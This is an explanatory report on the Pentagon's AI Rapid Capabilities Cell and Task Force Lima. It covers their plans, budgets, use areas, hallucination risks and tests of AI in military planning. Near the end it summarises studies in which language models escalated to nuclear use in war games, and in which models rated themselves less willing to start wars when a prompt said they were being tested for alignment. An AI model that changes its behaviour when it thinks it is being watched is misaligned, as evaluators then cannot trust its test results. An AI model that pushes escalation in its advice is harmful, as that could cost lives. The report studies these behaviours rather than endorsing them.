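# The generative AI pilots of the Pentagon's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, as planned and as carried out

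## How the Pentagon came to plan generative AI pilots, 2023 to 2024

On 11 December 2024 the US Department of Defense set up the Artificial Intelligence Rapid Capabilities Cell (AI RCC) to speed up its use of generative AI, meaning software that produces text, computer code, images or other content on request. The department had chosen fifteen areas of military and administrative work, and gave the cell about $100 million to start pilots (limited trials with real users) and related testing. The cell took over from Task Force Lima, a temporary group that had spent more than a year asking the rest of the department what it wanted from the technology and what could go wrong with it.

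Officials in 2023 and 2024 used some names that have since changed. President Trump rebranded the Department of Defense as the Department of War in 2025, although a formal change needs an act of Congress (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which houses the cell, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

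### Language models and hallucination

In these years, the Pentagon mostly used "generative AI" to mean large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on a vast amount of text so that it learns which words tend to follow which others. Given a prompt, the model writes a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. This basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true, so the model can produce false statements that sound plausible.

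The resulting plausible falsehoods are usually called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

Part of their explanation is statistical. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong after its first round of training, even if the text contained no errors. They also prove a more general bound on a model's rate of false output. It is at least roughly twice the rate of mistakes the model makes when used to sort valid statements from random errors in a test set containing half of each.

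The other part concerns grading. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that expresses uncertainty. Developers tune their models to score well.

How far better engineering can reduce hallucination is still in dispute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, and evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. These can both be true, in which case errors would become rarer but someone would still have to check the output.

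Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A White House memorandum of October 2024 defines one as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, includes the definition.

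### The offices involved

CDAO, the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, mostly adapts technology that others have built. "We're not here to build models. We're here to operationalize them," Navy Capt. M. Xavier Lugo, the commander of Task Force Lima, said in DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD’s vision* (2023).

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys commercial technology for the military. Munoz reported in *Pentagon rolls out new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* that DIU's job in the cell was to be "the front door" for companies of all sizes. Both offices depend on the armed services, which DIU calls the department's "engines of scale", to spread a tool once it works.

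The combatant commands are the headquarters that run US military operations, each for a region such as the Indo-Pacific or for a function such as cyber operations. Their staffs read and write a great deal. At a March 2024 event with Lugo, Air Force Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran CDAO's experiments with the commands, said that keeping a commander informed about an area takes "hundreds and hundreds of hours" (transcript in CSIS, *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD*, 2024).

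### Task Force Lima

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and took the department by surprise. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks responded on 10 August 2023 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023). "Lima" stands for L in the military spelling alphabet. The group began with LLMs and kept the name when its scope widened. CDAO chaired it, alongside the Pentagon offices for policy, research, acquisition, intelligence and information systems. Hicks set it five objectives:

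- speed up promising generative AI projects;
- join scattered research and development efforts into one community of practice;
- evaluate solutions across everything a new tool touches, from doctrine and training to personnel and facilities;
- educate the workforce and build a culture of responsible use;
- coordinate with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry.

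Hicks also set a limit of 18 months. Without one, Lugo said at the CSIS event, the group would have studied the problem forever.

The department's leaders were wary at first. Craig Martell, then head of CDAO, said in Defense One's *The Pentagon just launched a generative AI task force* (2023) that a model could write the first draft of a document, because the officer who sent it to superiors would correct it first and take responsibility for it. He said the risk of hallucination was too high for "anything kinetic" (the use of lethal weapons). For cases in between, he would consider whether the user could easily check the text. Hicks said in November 2023 that most commercial LLM systems were not yet mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*.

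The task force's first product was interim guidance, which Hicks had asked for within 45 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense Department stands up generative AI task force*. Lugo said the guidance took 30 days and made two main points. The first was that existing rules still applied, so nobody should paste controlled information into ChatGPT. The second was that a human was always accountable. An officer who submitted a machine-written report was its author, and a commander who acted on it was responsible for the decision. The services could set stricter rules, and the Space Force soon paused all use of web-based generative AI tools by its members.

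Meanwhile the task force collected proposed uses through an online portal. Digital Watch's undated brief, *Pentagon’s new initiative Task Force Lima explores the military potential*, gives a count of more than 160. By November 2023 Lugo and Hicks were both citing about 180, and a CDAO official put the figure at nearly 200 in the Department of Defense's *Trust, Responsibility at Core of DoD Approach to AI* (2023). By March 2024 it was close to 230, and by the end officials spoke only of "hundreds". The submissions were mostly ideas, and they came from everyone from junior enlisted troops to Strategic Command. Some units had already begun working with the tools, but the totals are little guide to how many.

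The ideas were not especially warlike. Lugo said in early 2024 that roughly 60% of them were requests for just a chatbot, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’*. Others wanted answers from the department's personnel manuals, or help for chaplains writing sermons. Hicks's examples ranged from debugging software to analysing battle damage faster. Even the dull tasks could go wrong. Lugo's favourite example was an email digest, which saves an officer from reading every message but could leave out one ordering the officer to a meeting with the boss.

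The test closest to a controlled trial took place in March 2024, during the ninth of CDAO's Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series in which combatant command staff tried new software every 90 days. Participants from several commands had very little time to recommend how to move supplies from one place to another. One group used a generative AI tool that displayed its sources so that users could catch hallucinations, and the other group worked without it. Strohmeyer told the CSIS audience that such tools showed promise for searching open-source material, spotting changes such as new roads, and writing first drafts. His account included no scores or times for the two groups, so it is only an encouraging report from the person in charge of the experiment.

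The task force closed in December 2024, sixteen months after Hicks's memo and two months before its 18-month limit. Radha Plumb, who by then headed CDAO, said it had made so much progress in twelve months that the department could move to execution. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* infers that the recommendations were ready by August and that organizing the cell took the other four months. The public heard almost nothing in between. In October a spokesperson told reporters that the department had always expected the work to take 12 to 18 months and that CDAO was still reviewing the findings, according to DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD’s plans for generative AI swirl*. The change of administration may also have affected the timing, since a full 18 months would have run into early 2025, after the Biden administration had left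 office.

### What the task force found and recommended

The public version of the findings, CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, is a few pages long. It contains no error rates, time savings or costs, so its claims about opportunity and risk rest on the task force's judgement. But its reasoning from problem to remedy is fairly easy to follow.

CDAO found widespread opportunities in operations and administration, but concluded that units would have to experiment to realize them. Units already running pilots were discovering unplanned uses, but they were also running into technical and policy problems, especially when they tried to expand small trials. CDAO's main recommendation was therefore to keep running pilots, quickly, and to build experimental environments where units could try a tool before the whole department got it. CDAO would lead that work, with support from DIU and the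 combatant commands.

The summary lists the technology's weaknesses as hallucination, poor explainability (it is hard to show why a model gave a particular answer), security vulnerabilities and limited testing techniques. Because of these weaknesses, according to the summary, leaders should deploy generative AI only where it suits the task, and users should understand its limits before any safety-critical or security-critical use. To make this practical, CDAO recommended placing test and evaluation teams inside the pilots, where they could observe failures as they happened, and giving users training and plain-language guidance. The Pentagon's operational test office would help CDAO watch for better testing methods.

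Even the most advanced pilots were already short of computing power, and many existed only because a technically skilled leader had pushed them through. CDAO wanted more capacity, in the cloud or on the department's premises, and wanted the department to tell suppliers how much classified cloud computing it expected to need. CDAO did not plan to build its own frontier models. Lugo had estimated that one would cost around half a billion dollars, plus the cost of constantly refreshing it, and saw "no point" in competing with the companies that already made them.

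The military wanted the newest models from those companies, but these were found outside the department, and a copy moved into a closed-off computing environment was safer but became outdated. Lugo liked to explain the problem by comparing the outside world to the wild, the department to a zoo, and the closed-off environments to cages. The recommendations to license frontier models for use inside the department, and to spend its own research money only where commercial products fell short of military needs, address this problem directly.

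Procurement and security rules were another obstacle. The Pentagon had developed its procurement process around hardware, which changes slowly, while a language model needs repeated testing and updating after purchase. Any system also needs a formal security approval, called an authority to operate, before it can run on a military network, and the approval process could not keep pace with the cybersecurity problems of generative AI. CDAO recommended a purchasing strategy written for generative AI, and provisional approvals for LLM services across the main cloud providers that every part of the department would accept. It also suggested using generative AI to help with the approval paperwork.

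Slow approval was also a security risk, because staff who could not get an official tool might use a public one. CDAO therefore wanted to expand two experimental chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, that already ran in secured environments.

### Lugo's caution and Plumb's hurry

Looking back after the task force had ended, Lugo named the importance of keeping a human in the loop as its biggest lesson. "This is not 'fire and forget' technology," Lugo said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, and every workflow needed people both in and on the loop. (Roughly, someone in the loop has to act before the process continues; someone on the loop watches and can step in.)

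Hallucination was not the only reason for this. In DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*, Lugo pointed out that the military could check a model's summaries because it had experts who had learned their subject by doing the slow reading themselves. If machines took over the reading, there might be nobody left in a generation or two who could check the summaries.

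At the cell's launch, Plumb told reporters that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were adopting AI faster and faster, and that this posed a significant national security risk. The American advantage, Clark reported in *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*, lay in the country's commercial sector and in the department's ability to bring commercial inventions into its missions. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already warned that without "responsible speed" the country risked losing ground to its competitors.

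The two officials partly agreed. Lugo thought people would learn the technology's limits only by using it, and Plumb's plan included a good deal of testing. But their arguments conflict over how much time to spend checking a model's work. A model can summarize thousands of documents in moments. If an officer must then read them all to make sure the summary is right, most of the time saved is lost. If the officer doesn't, the summary may leave out the email about the meeting. Someone worried mainly about rivals will want to check less. Yet competition with rivals is only a reason to find useful tools soon, and it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular tool is useful.

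The recommendations were meant to satisfy both by running testing and fielding together. Pilots would start at once with testers inside them, approval would be provisional, and only the pilots that worked would expand. This seems sensible, but the testers would depend on the same evaluation methods that CDAO had just described as limited. The public summary also sets no passing mark, although Lugo had spoken in 2023 of acceptability criteria, a standard that a model would have to meet for each type of use, much as a self-driving car might qualify for some road conditions and not others. Nor does the summary contain an explicit rule that a person must review a model's output, only more general advice about suitable uses and informed users.

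Plumb announced the cell on 11 December 2024 to carry out the recommendations. CDAO would run it in partnership with DIU, and some of the task force's staff would move to it. According to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*, the cell would first find promising tools and test them quickly, then decide whether they helped their users and could work at scale, and finally buy the successful ones for wide use. Plumb declined to give a date for that last step because it depended on how well the technology performed, but pointed to a data-sharing system for the combatant commands that had gone from experiment to first working version in nine to twelve months. Plumb left office less than two months later, when the administration changed.

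## The fifteen areas of use named in December 2024

Task Force Lima looked at hundreds of tasks that AI might speed up or improve, and sorted them into the fifteen areas. The department's fact sheet puts them in two groups, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*. Eight concern warfighting:

- command and control (C2) and decision support
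- cyber operations
- information operations
- intelligence activities
- logistics
- operational planning
- uncrewed and autonomous systems
- weapons development and testing

Seven concern enterprise management, roughly the running of the department as an organization:

- enterprise logistics and supply chain
- financial systems
- health care information management
- human resources
- legal analysis and compliance
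- procurement processes
- software development and cybersecurity

The public documents name the areas but no tasks within them. "Logistics" could mean a chatbot that answers questions about shipping forms, or a program that proposes where to send fuel in a war. Jonathan Elliott, the cell's acting director, would not go into detail because of classification rules in an interview about half a year after the launch, according to SIGNAL Media's *Novel DoD Group Begins Prototype Production*. After the rebranding as the Department of War, CDAO's web page *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* still listed the same fifteen headings without tasks.

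Elliott gave SIGNAL Media some general examples, including complex logistics, condensing more data than analysts can read, financial analysis and audit, and the analysis of personnel data. At a conference in June 2025 he added debugging code, cybersecurity and chatbots for office research, MeriTalk reported. Anything more specific is guesswork, so the examples below are illustrations unless they are attributed to Elliott.

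Elliott told SIGNAL Media that if a prototype solved one specific logistics problem, the cell would know that logistics was a suitable field for generative AI. The vagueness of the areas makes that inference less reliable. A tool that handles shipping forms well is weak evidence that generative AI can help supply fuel in a war, though both tasks count as logistics.

### Five areas of warfighting

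In command and control, a staff tracks where forces are, the commander decides what they should do, and the staff sends out the orders. Elizabeth Frost, who leads Air Force experiments on the subject, said the people doing this work must make sense of "vast amounts of complex data" under intense time pressure (Edwards, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, 2026). A language model could pick out the few messages from the last hour that change the staff's understanding of the situation, or list possible responses. It would need current data on positions, fuel and ammunition. If one position is ten minutes old, the model may recommend a strike on friendly troops, and there is little time for anyone to notice the error.

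Operational planning is slower. A staff works out a plan from a higher headquarters' order, the available intelligence and a list of forces. Early on, the staff writes a mission analysis, which sets out what the order requires, what limits apply, and which points are known facts and which are assumptions. A model could draft that document from the orders and intelligence reports, many of them classified. Mistakes at this stage carry into later planning. If the draft omits a ban on flying over a neighboring country, planners may build the whole air campaign around a forbidden route.

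Elliott described logistics only as "complex". Plumb said at the launch that the aim was to get the right equipment to the right places at the right time, according to AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell*. Conventional software already calculates routes and loads, so a language model would probably help most with the text around those calculations. It could go through supply reports from many units, find three that describe the same shortage, and put the figures into a table for the planning software. The tool would need stock levels, transport schedules and the reports themselves, which may already be late or wrong. An error could leave a unit without fuel or send trucks down a dangerous road unnecessarily.

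Elliott was clearest about intelligence. He said analysts have more data than people can look at, and that frontier models could combine it, summarize it and pick out the key points. The data would include classified reports, intercepted messages and foreign news. One likely error is that a summary leaves out a qualification. If a source "may have seen" a missile launcher and the summary mentions only a launcher, the commander won't know that the sighting was uncertain.

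Cyber operations cover defending military networks and attacking other people's. Elliott spoke of cybersecurity only in general terms. A model could search login records for signs of a break-in or explain what captured malicious software does. It would need network logs and lists of known weaknesses, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into the tool. A missed intrusion could leave an intruder inside the network, while a false alarm could lead defenders to disconnect a working supply system. But some of this work is easy to check, because engineers can run a repaired program on a test network before they rely on it.

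### What a 2% error rate means for 200 supply reports

Suppose a logistics staff has a model summarize 200 supply reports, one summary for each. Suppose also that each summary has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, independently of the others. Both numbers are invented. Then:

- expected number of wrong summaries = 200 × 0.02 = 4
- chance that all 200 are right = 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018
- chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.018 ≈ 98%

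A tool that is right 98% of the time will almost always produce batches containing errors, and the staff won't know where they are.

Spot checks can easily miss errors. If 2% of summaries are wrong, an officer who compares 20 randomly chosen ones with their originals has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of finding no errors. Checking all 200 at three minutes each takes ten hours. If the officer catches nine errors in ten, the error rate falls to 0.2%, but there is still about a one-in-three chance that at least one error remains. For an unchecked batch to have a 95% chance of being error-free, the tool could get only about one summary in 3,900 wrong.

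Real errors would probably not be independent. A model might misread an abbreviation that one battalion uses, and so get all of that battalion's reports wrong. At the same average error rate, clustered errors make a batch with no errors more likely. They also make the bad batches worse, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. But an officer who finds one such error knows where to look for the rest.

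If the tool links every figure to the line it came from, an officer can confirm a figure in seconds. Links don't reveal omissions, because a shortage left out of the summary has no link. The staff could also save time by fully checking only the reports on which a decision depends, if the summaries are good enough to show which reports those are.

All of this assumes that users know a model wrote the text. Lugo told Nextgov in early 2024 that much of the task force's work concerned how the technology could run "in the background without the humans even knowing that it's there". People are unlikely to check for a model's mistakes if they don't know it is being used.

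### Finance, personnel, health care and supply

Elliott named financial management and audit as uses that companies had already found for generative AI. The department needs help in these areas. Stone reported in *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances* (2026) that it failed its ninth annual audit in a row in November 2026, although an official said that most of its units had passed for the first time. An AI-generated summary attached to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026) mentions 149 management systems and 50-year-old code. Given access to the ledgers and contracts, a language model could match a payment in one system to an invoice in another when the two descriptions differ. A wrong match might cause a double payment or a misstated balance, but accountants can check for such errors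 without the model because totals have to agree.

In human resources, Elliott mentioned "analysis" but did not say of what. A model might estimate from service records which specialties will soon run short of people, or tell a sergeant how much leave remains. Personnel files are private, and they record past decisions, including unfair ones that a model could reproduce. Somebody would soon correct a wrong answer about leave, but a wrong summary given to a promotion board could damage the career of someone who might never find out why.

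On health care, Elliott mentioned only the size of the military's system. An obvious use would be to summarize a patient's record before an appointment or draft the doctor's notes afterwards. Either would require medical records, which are subject to privacy rules. A summary that left out a penicillin allergy could kill the patient, though the doctor can also ask the patient about allergies.

The fact sheet doesn't explain how "enterprise logistics and supply chain" differs from the "logistics" on the warfighting list. Presumably the first covers buying, storing and tracing goods, and the second covers moving them to troops in the field. As an analogy, Elliott said he could ask a frontier model for all the components on his home computer's main circuit board, and from that one request it would identify the board, search the internet, retrieve the documents, extract the data and fill in a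 spreadsheet. A military version might use parts lists and suppliers' records to trace the chips in a radio back to their makers. If the model misidentified the radio at the start, every later step could work correctly and still produce a table about the wrong radio. A subtler error could hide that a chip's only factory is in a rival country.

The other six areas range from routine work to weapons development. For software development and cybersecurity, Elliott gave the example of debugging code, where programmers can test most fixes immediately. Procurement staff could use a model to compare bids with the stated requirements. Lawyers could use one to find the regulations that govern a contract, but would have to look up each citation in case the model had invented it. Weapons engineers could use one to search old test reports for similar failures, though missing a report might mean repeating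 an accident. For uncrewed and autonomous systems, a model could turn an operator's spoken order into a route for a drone, and a misunderstanding would send the drone the wrong way. Information operations are meant to influence what foreign audiences or commanders believe. A model could translate or draft messages for these operations, but a false or clumsy message could discredit the sender. A single accuracy standard would make little sense for such different uses. Plumb told reporters that the required reliability would vary "use case by use case", DefenseScoop reported.

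### Elliott's case for borrowing from industry

Elliott expected success across so many areas because companies already use generative AI for finance, email and complex data analysis. The department does the same kinds of work on a huge scale, so he argued that it could "lift and shift" the commercial uses into its own equivalents. But he also told SIGNAL Media that generative AI "is not the solution for everything".

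The argument is fairly strong for office work. An invoice or a leave request looks much the same in the Army as in a large company, so a commercial model has been trained on plenty of similar text. Mistakes are usually reversible, and someone nearby can recognize them. The main obstacle is the state of the records. The department's datasets are "vast but fragmented", according to the Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, and the rights to use them complicate contracts with AI vendors. The department's size increases any savings but also makes the data harder to combine.

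The argument is weaker for military operations, partly because data is scarce. Elliott listed "low-information spaces" among the warfighting uses, yet commercial successes mostly come from places with a lot of information. The department stores enormous amounts of data, but nobody has records of a modern naval war between great powers. Models may also lack the vocabulary. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reported that Col. John Ohlund, who directs an Air Force team working on battle management, warned about language models not trained in military jargon and acronyms.

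The military also differs from companies in the adversaries it faces. Companies have to deal with fraud, but foreign intelligence services don't usually fabricate a retailer's sales figures. In a war, an enemy would have strong reason to plant documents that a summarizing tool would pick up.

The biggest difference is probably that the department has no quick way to check a model's work. A company that uses a model to forecast demand finds out within weeks whether the forecast was right. A headquarters may never carry out the plan that a model helped write, and if it does, a bad outcome might be due to the plan, the enemy or luck. The department therefore has to rely on exercises and artificial tests in the areas where commercial experience helps least.

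### Tests of AI in military planning

The Air Force has run some of these exercises under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, held in 2025, the task was to choose the best available weapon for an identified target, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software teams had only two weeks to build their tools.

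The tools did much better in the third experiment, in September 2025. Seven teams, six of them from industry, brought tools to Las Vegas to work on problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48% of those by human staff, who took about 19 minutes. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations.

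Ohlund also gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately stressed the human participants and given them problems outside their training. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of real data. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could process them. Producing options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning, and Ohlund said that none of the industry tools was ready for operational use. The comparison is also lopsided because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. It is unclear from the Air Force's account which tools used language models.

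*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on mission analysis. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each a packet of ten to twelve documents with gaps and contradictions, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for judging the resulting briefs. A language model graded the briefs. On a sample of them, it agreed only moderately with four trained planners, about as well as the planners agreed with one another.

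The best of twenty models met 62% of the requirements. Overall, the models met 58% of the requirements whose answer appeared in a single document, 49% of those that involved combining several facts, and 33% of those that the writer had to infer. About 60% of the missed points were omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one case the packet named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". The briefs also contained, on average, three to five of the mistakes the experts had listed, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so the study can't show whether people would have done better.

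The 97% and the 62% measure different things but are reasonably consistent. In the Air Force experiment, people had already defined the problem and the winning company had tidied the data, whereas in *MA-Bench* the models had to identify the problem from messy documents. If this explains the gap, the department can expect more from tools that generate options within a well-defined task than from tools that define the task for a commander.

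Crisis decisions are even harder to test. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose a public signal and an actual move without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 86%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

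Nobody at the cell has publicly proposed letting a model make such choices, and models playing a war game may behave differently from models advising a real staff. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that a small change in a prompt's wording can change models' answers. Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, varying the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. Across 12,800 answers, adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from about 21 to 7. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models; with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. Both the scenario and the hint were very bare. But a decision-support tool that looks cautious when its prompt mentions a test could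 give more aggressive advice on the same facts when the prompt doesn't, so testers would need to try it with and without the mention.

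## The $100 million plan for pilots, sandboxes and computing power

Testing that could catch such problems takes computers, data, users and time, and part of the cell's budget was meant to pay for these. At the launch Plumb split the $100 million four ways, Breaking Defense reported:

| Part of the plan | Amount | Schedule given in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts for small and non-traditional companies | $40 million | Awards in mid-January 2025 |
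| Four pilots of frontier models | $35 million | Start "immediately" |
| Computing power and four sandboxes | $20 million | Two in January 2025, two by summer |
| User trials in the Global Information Dominance Experiments | $5 million | Part of a quarterly series |

The pilots would cover four of the fifteen areas, two from warfighting and two from enterprise management, and would run in 90-day increments with combatant commands. It is unclear which four. GovCIO Media & Research reported that the cell would focus first on command and control, decision support, software development and cybersecurity. But these subjects make up only two headings on the department's list, and Clark's official story used nearly the same words as examples of the full range of fifteen.

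The department announced only totals for the pilots and the sandboxes, which average $8.75 million per pilot and $5 million per sandbox. A pilot that needed classified data could have cost far more than one that didn't.

The $100 million plan was small by the standards of the AI industry. Lugo estimated that building a single frontier model would cost five times as much, so the cell could only test and adapt models that companies had already made. All of the money came from research budgets for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. If a tool worked, the department would have to find more money to deploy it widely.

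The department also planned related spending outside the $100 million, including $20 million for data preparation with Scale AI, a company that labels and organizes data for AI developers, and $10 million for testing tools. Spending as much on data as on computing power seems reasonable, given how scattered the department's records are.

### From sandbox to wider use

Consider again a tool that summarizes supply reports. Its maker could send a pitch video to Tradewinds, CDAO's online marketplace, or a written proposal to DIU, according to AFCEA. If the cell took it on, the announcements imply roughly this sequence:

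1. In a sandbox, engineers run the tool on old or invented supply reports and see what it leaves out. No real convoy depends on the answer.
2. In a pilot, a combatant command's logistics staff uses the tool in its own work for 90 days. Testers record the failures, the company changes the tool, and the next increment begins.
3. In one of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, staff from several commands try it and tell the developers what they think.
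4. Security officials decide whether the tool may run on operational networks. CDAO (2024) had recommended provisional approvals so that this step would not hold everything up.
5. CDAO, a military service or a combatant command pays for wider use.

The order can't be strict, since a pilot on a live network would need some kind of security approval before it started. Elliott also wanted testing throughout development. He told SIGNAL Media that the cell would run frequent small tests, using each to plan the next round of work, instead of one large test at the end. This suits generative AI because a supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year, and each replacement can introduce new errors.

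Before the last step, the cell would ask whether the technology worked, whether its intended users used it, and whether the department could scale and sustain it. The department did not publish criteria for answering yes. If the supply tool saved a staff half its reading time but missed one shortage in fifty, the cell could not decide from Plumb's questions alone whether to expand, fix or drop it. The answer to the second question could also be misleading, since people may keep using a convenient tool whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

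The department also did not publish a rule for what results would end a pilot. The 90-day increments gave the cell regular chances to stop, but they also made it easy to give a disappointing tool another increment, particularly when its developers could promise that a better model was coming. A rule written in advance would have made such extensions harder.

The cell could have published the passing mark and kept the test questions secret, so that companies couldn't tune their products to the exact test. An enemy could learn something from the failure rate that the military accepts in a cyber tool, but that reason for secrecy hardly applies to software that answers questions about leave.

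According to ExecutiveGov, CDAO planned to release draft metrics in mid-January 2025 for Open DAGIR, its approach to letting several vendors' products work together while the government keeps ownership of its data. The metrics would track how well CDAO was following that approach, which would not show whether a tool wrote good summaries.

### Four sandboxes, one for each cloud company

In this plan, a sandbox is a separate computing environment on a government network where developers and users can test models before operational use. Plumb promised one each from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to DefenseScoop, these companies were already vendors in the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion program through which the military buys cloud computing.

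Having four sandboxes would give the cell more models to test, because cloud companies did not all offer the same ones. In late 2024, for instance, a customer could rent OpenAI's leading models through Microsoft but not through Amazon. The disadvantage was that the department would have to secure four environments and supply data to each, and a tool that ran well in one might need changes to run in another.

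As a rough guide to what $5 million could buy, suppose that renting one AI chip costs $5 an hour and that the whole sum goes on chips. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is generous. Then:

- chip-hours = $5,000,000 ÷ $5 = 1,000,000
- chips running all year = 1,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 114

That would be plenty for comparing existing models on thousands of documents or adjusting a small model to military vocabulary, but far too little to train a frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips, or to give the whole department a chatbot.

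There is no public evidence that any of the four sandboxes opened. Plans for a sandbox had already been delayed once. In early 2024, Lugo's task force was preparing to release one within 30 days, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon*. Lugo, who said people asked about it "at least twice a day", wanted it to include an area for collecting metrics.

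After the cell's launch, Elliott told GovCIO Media & Research that "a sandbox", in the singular, was among the cell's goals. Under Plumb's schedule, two sandboxes should have been running by June 2025, with two more nearly due, but that month MeriTalk still listed sandboxes only as a department investment. By July 2026, CDAO's web page for the cell mentioned investments in "foundational AI infrastructure and tools" but named no working sandbox.

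The sandboxes may have opened without a public announcement. Outsiders can't see into a government network, and the department has little need to advertise a test environment. The cell may also have changed its plans, since CDAO later credited it with launching GenAI.mil, which served far more people than a sandbox would. In November 2026 Vincent reported that experts were urging the renamed office to share more information with the public, as CDAO used to do.

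### User trials and small companies

The $5 million for user trials went to the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series that existed before the cell and has a broader purpose. HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*, a summary of budget documents, describes the series as a way to improve military processes and the connections between digital systems. An experiment could therefore take place on schedule without involving a language model.

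The cell wanted staff from the combatant commands to test frontier models in these experiments and give developers feedback in real time. According to Breaking Defense, the most successful tools would go into immediate use. The cell's web page does not show whether the 2025 experiments tested frontier models, and it gives no results. The March 2024 trial with supply planners took place before the cell existed.

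User feedback is better for finding some faults than others. An officer will notice at once that a tool is slow or doesn't recognize the name of a port, but won't notice that a summary leaves out a shortage unless they have read the original report. To find omissions, somebody has to prepare the scenario with known answers and score the users' work against them. A comparison between a group with the tool and one without it, like the one in March 2024, would suit this well.

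The largest part of the plan, $40 million, went through Small Business Innovation Research, a federal program that reserves research money for small companies. Plumb said in December 2024 that about 400 companies had applied and that CDAO was still choosing among them. Their proposals ranged from adapting commercial products for health care and finance to autonomy in warfare, according to Federal News Network. Split evenly, the money would have given each applicant $100,000, so CDAO presumably meant to reject most of them.

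CDAO's public web page about the cell doesn't make clear whether the office made the awards in mid-January, or at all. The page names no winners, but that is only weak evidence that the awards never happened, because the government normally records small-business contracts in separate databases. Even a full list of winners wouldn't show whether the products worked or whether any unit used them.

### Who would do the testing

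The plan needed skilled testers as well as tools. CDAO published a generative AI version of its Responsible AI Toolkit, which can be downloaded from the cell's web page. It is unclear whether any of the $10 million for testing tools paid for it. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for its efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

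By February 2026, CDAO had filled only three of the division's ten authorized posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A 2023 memo had authorized the posts, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's audit at length.

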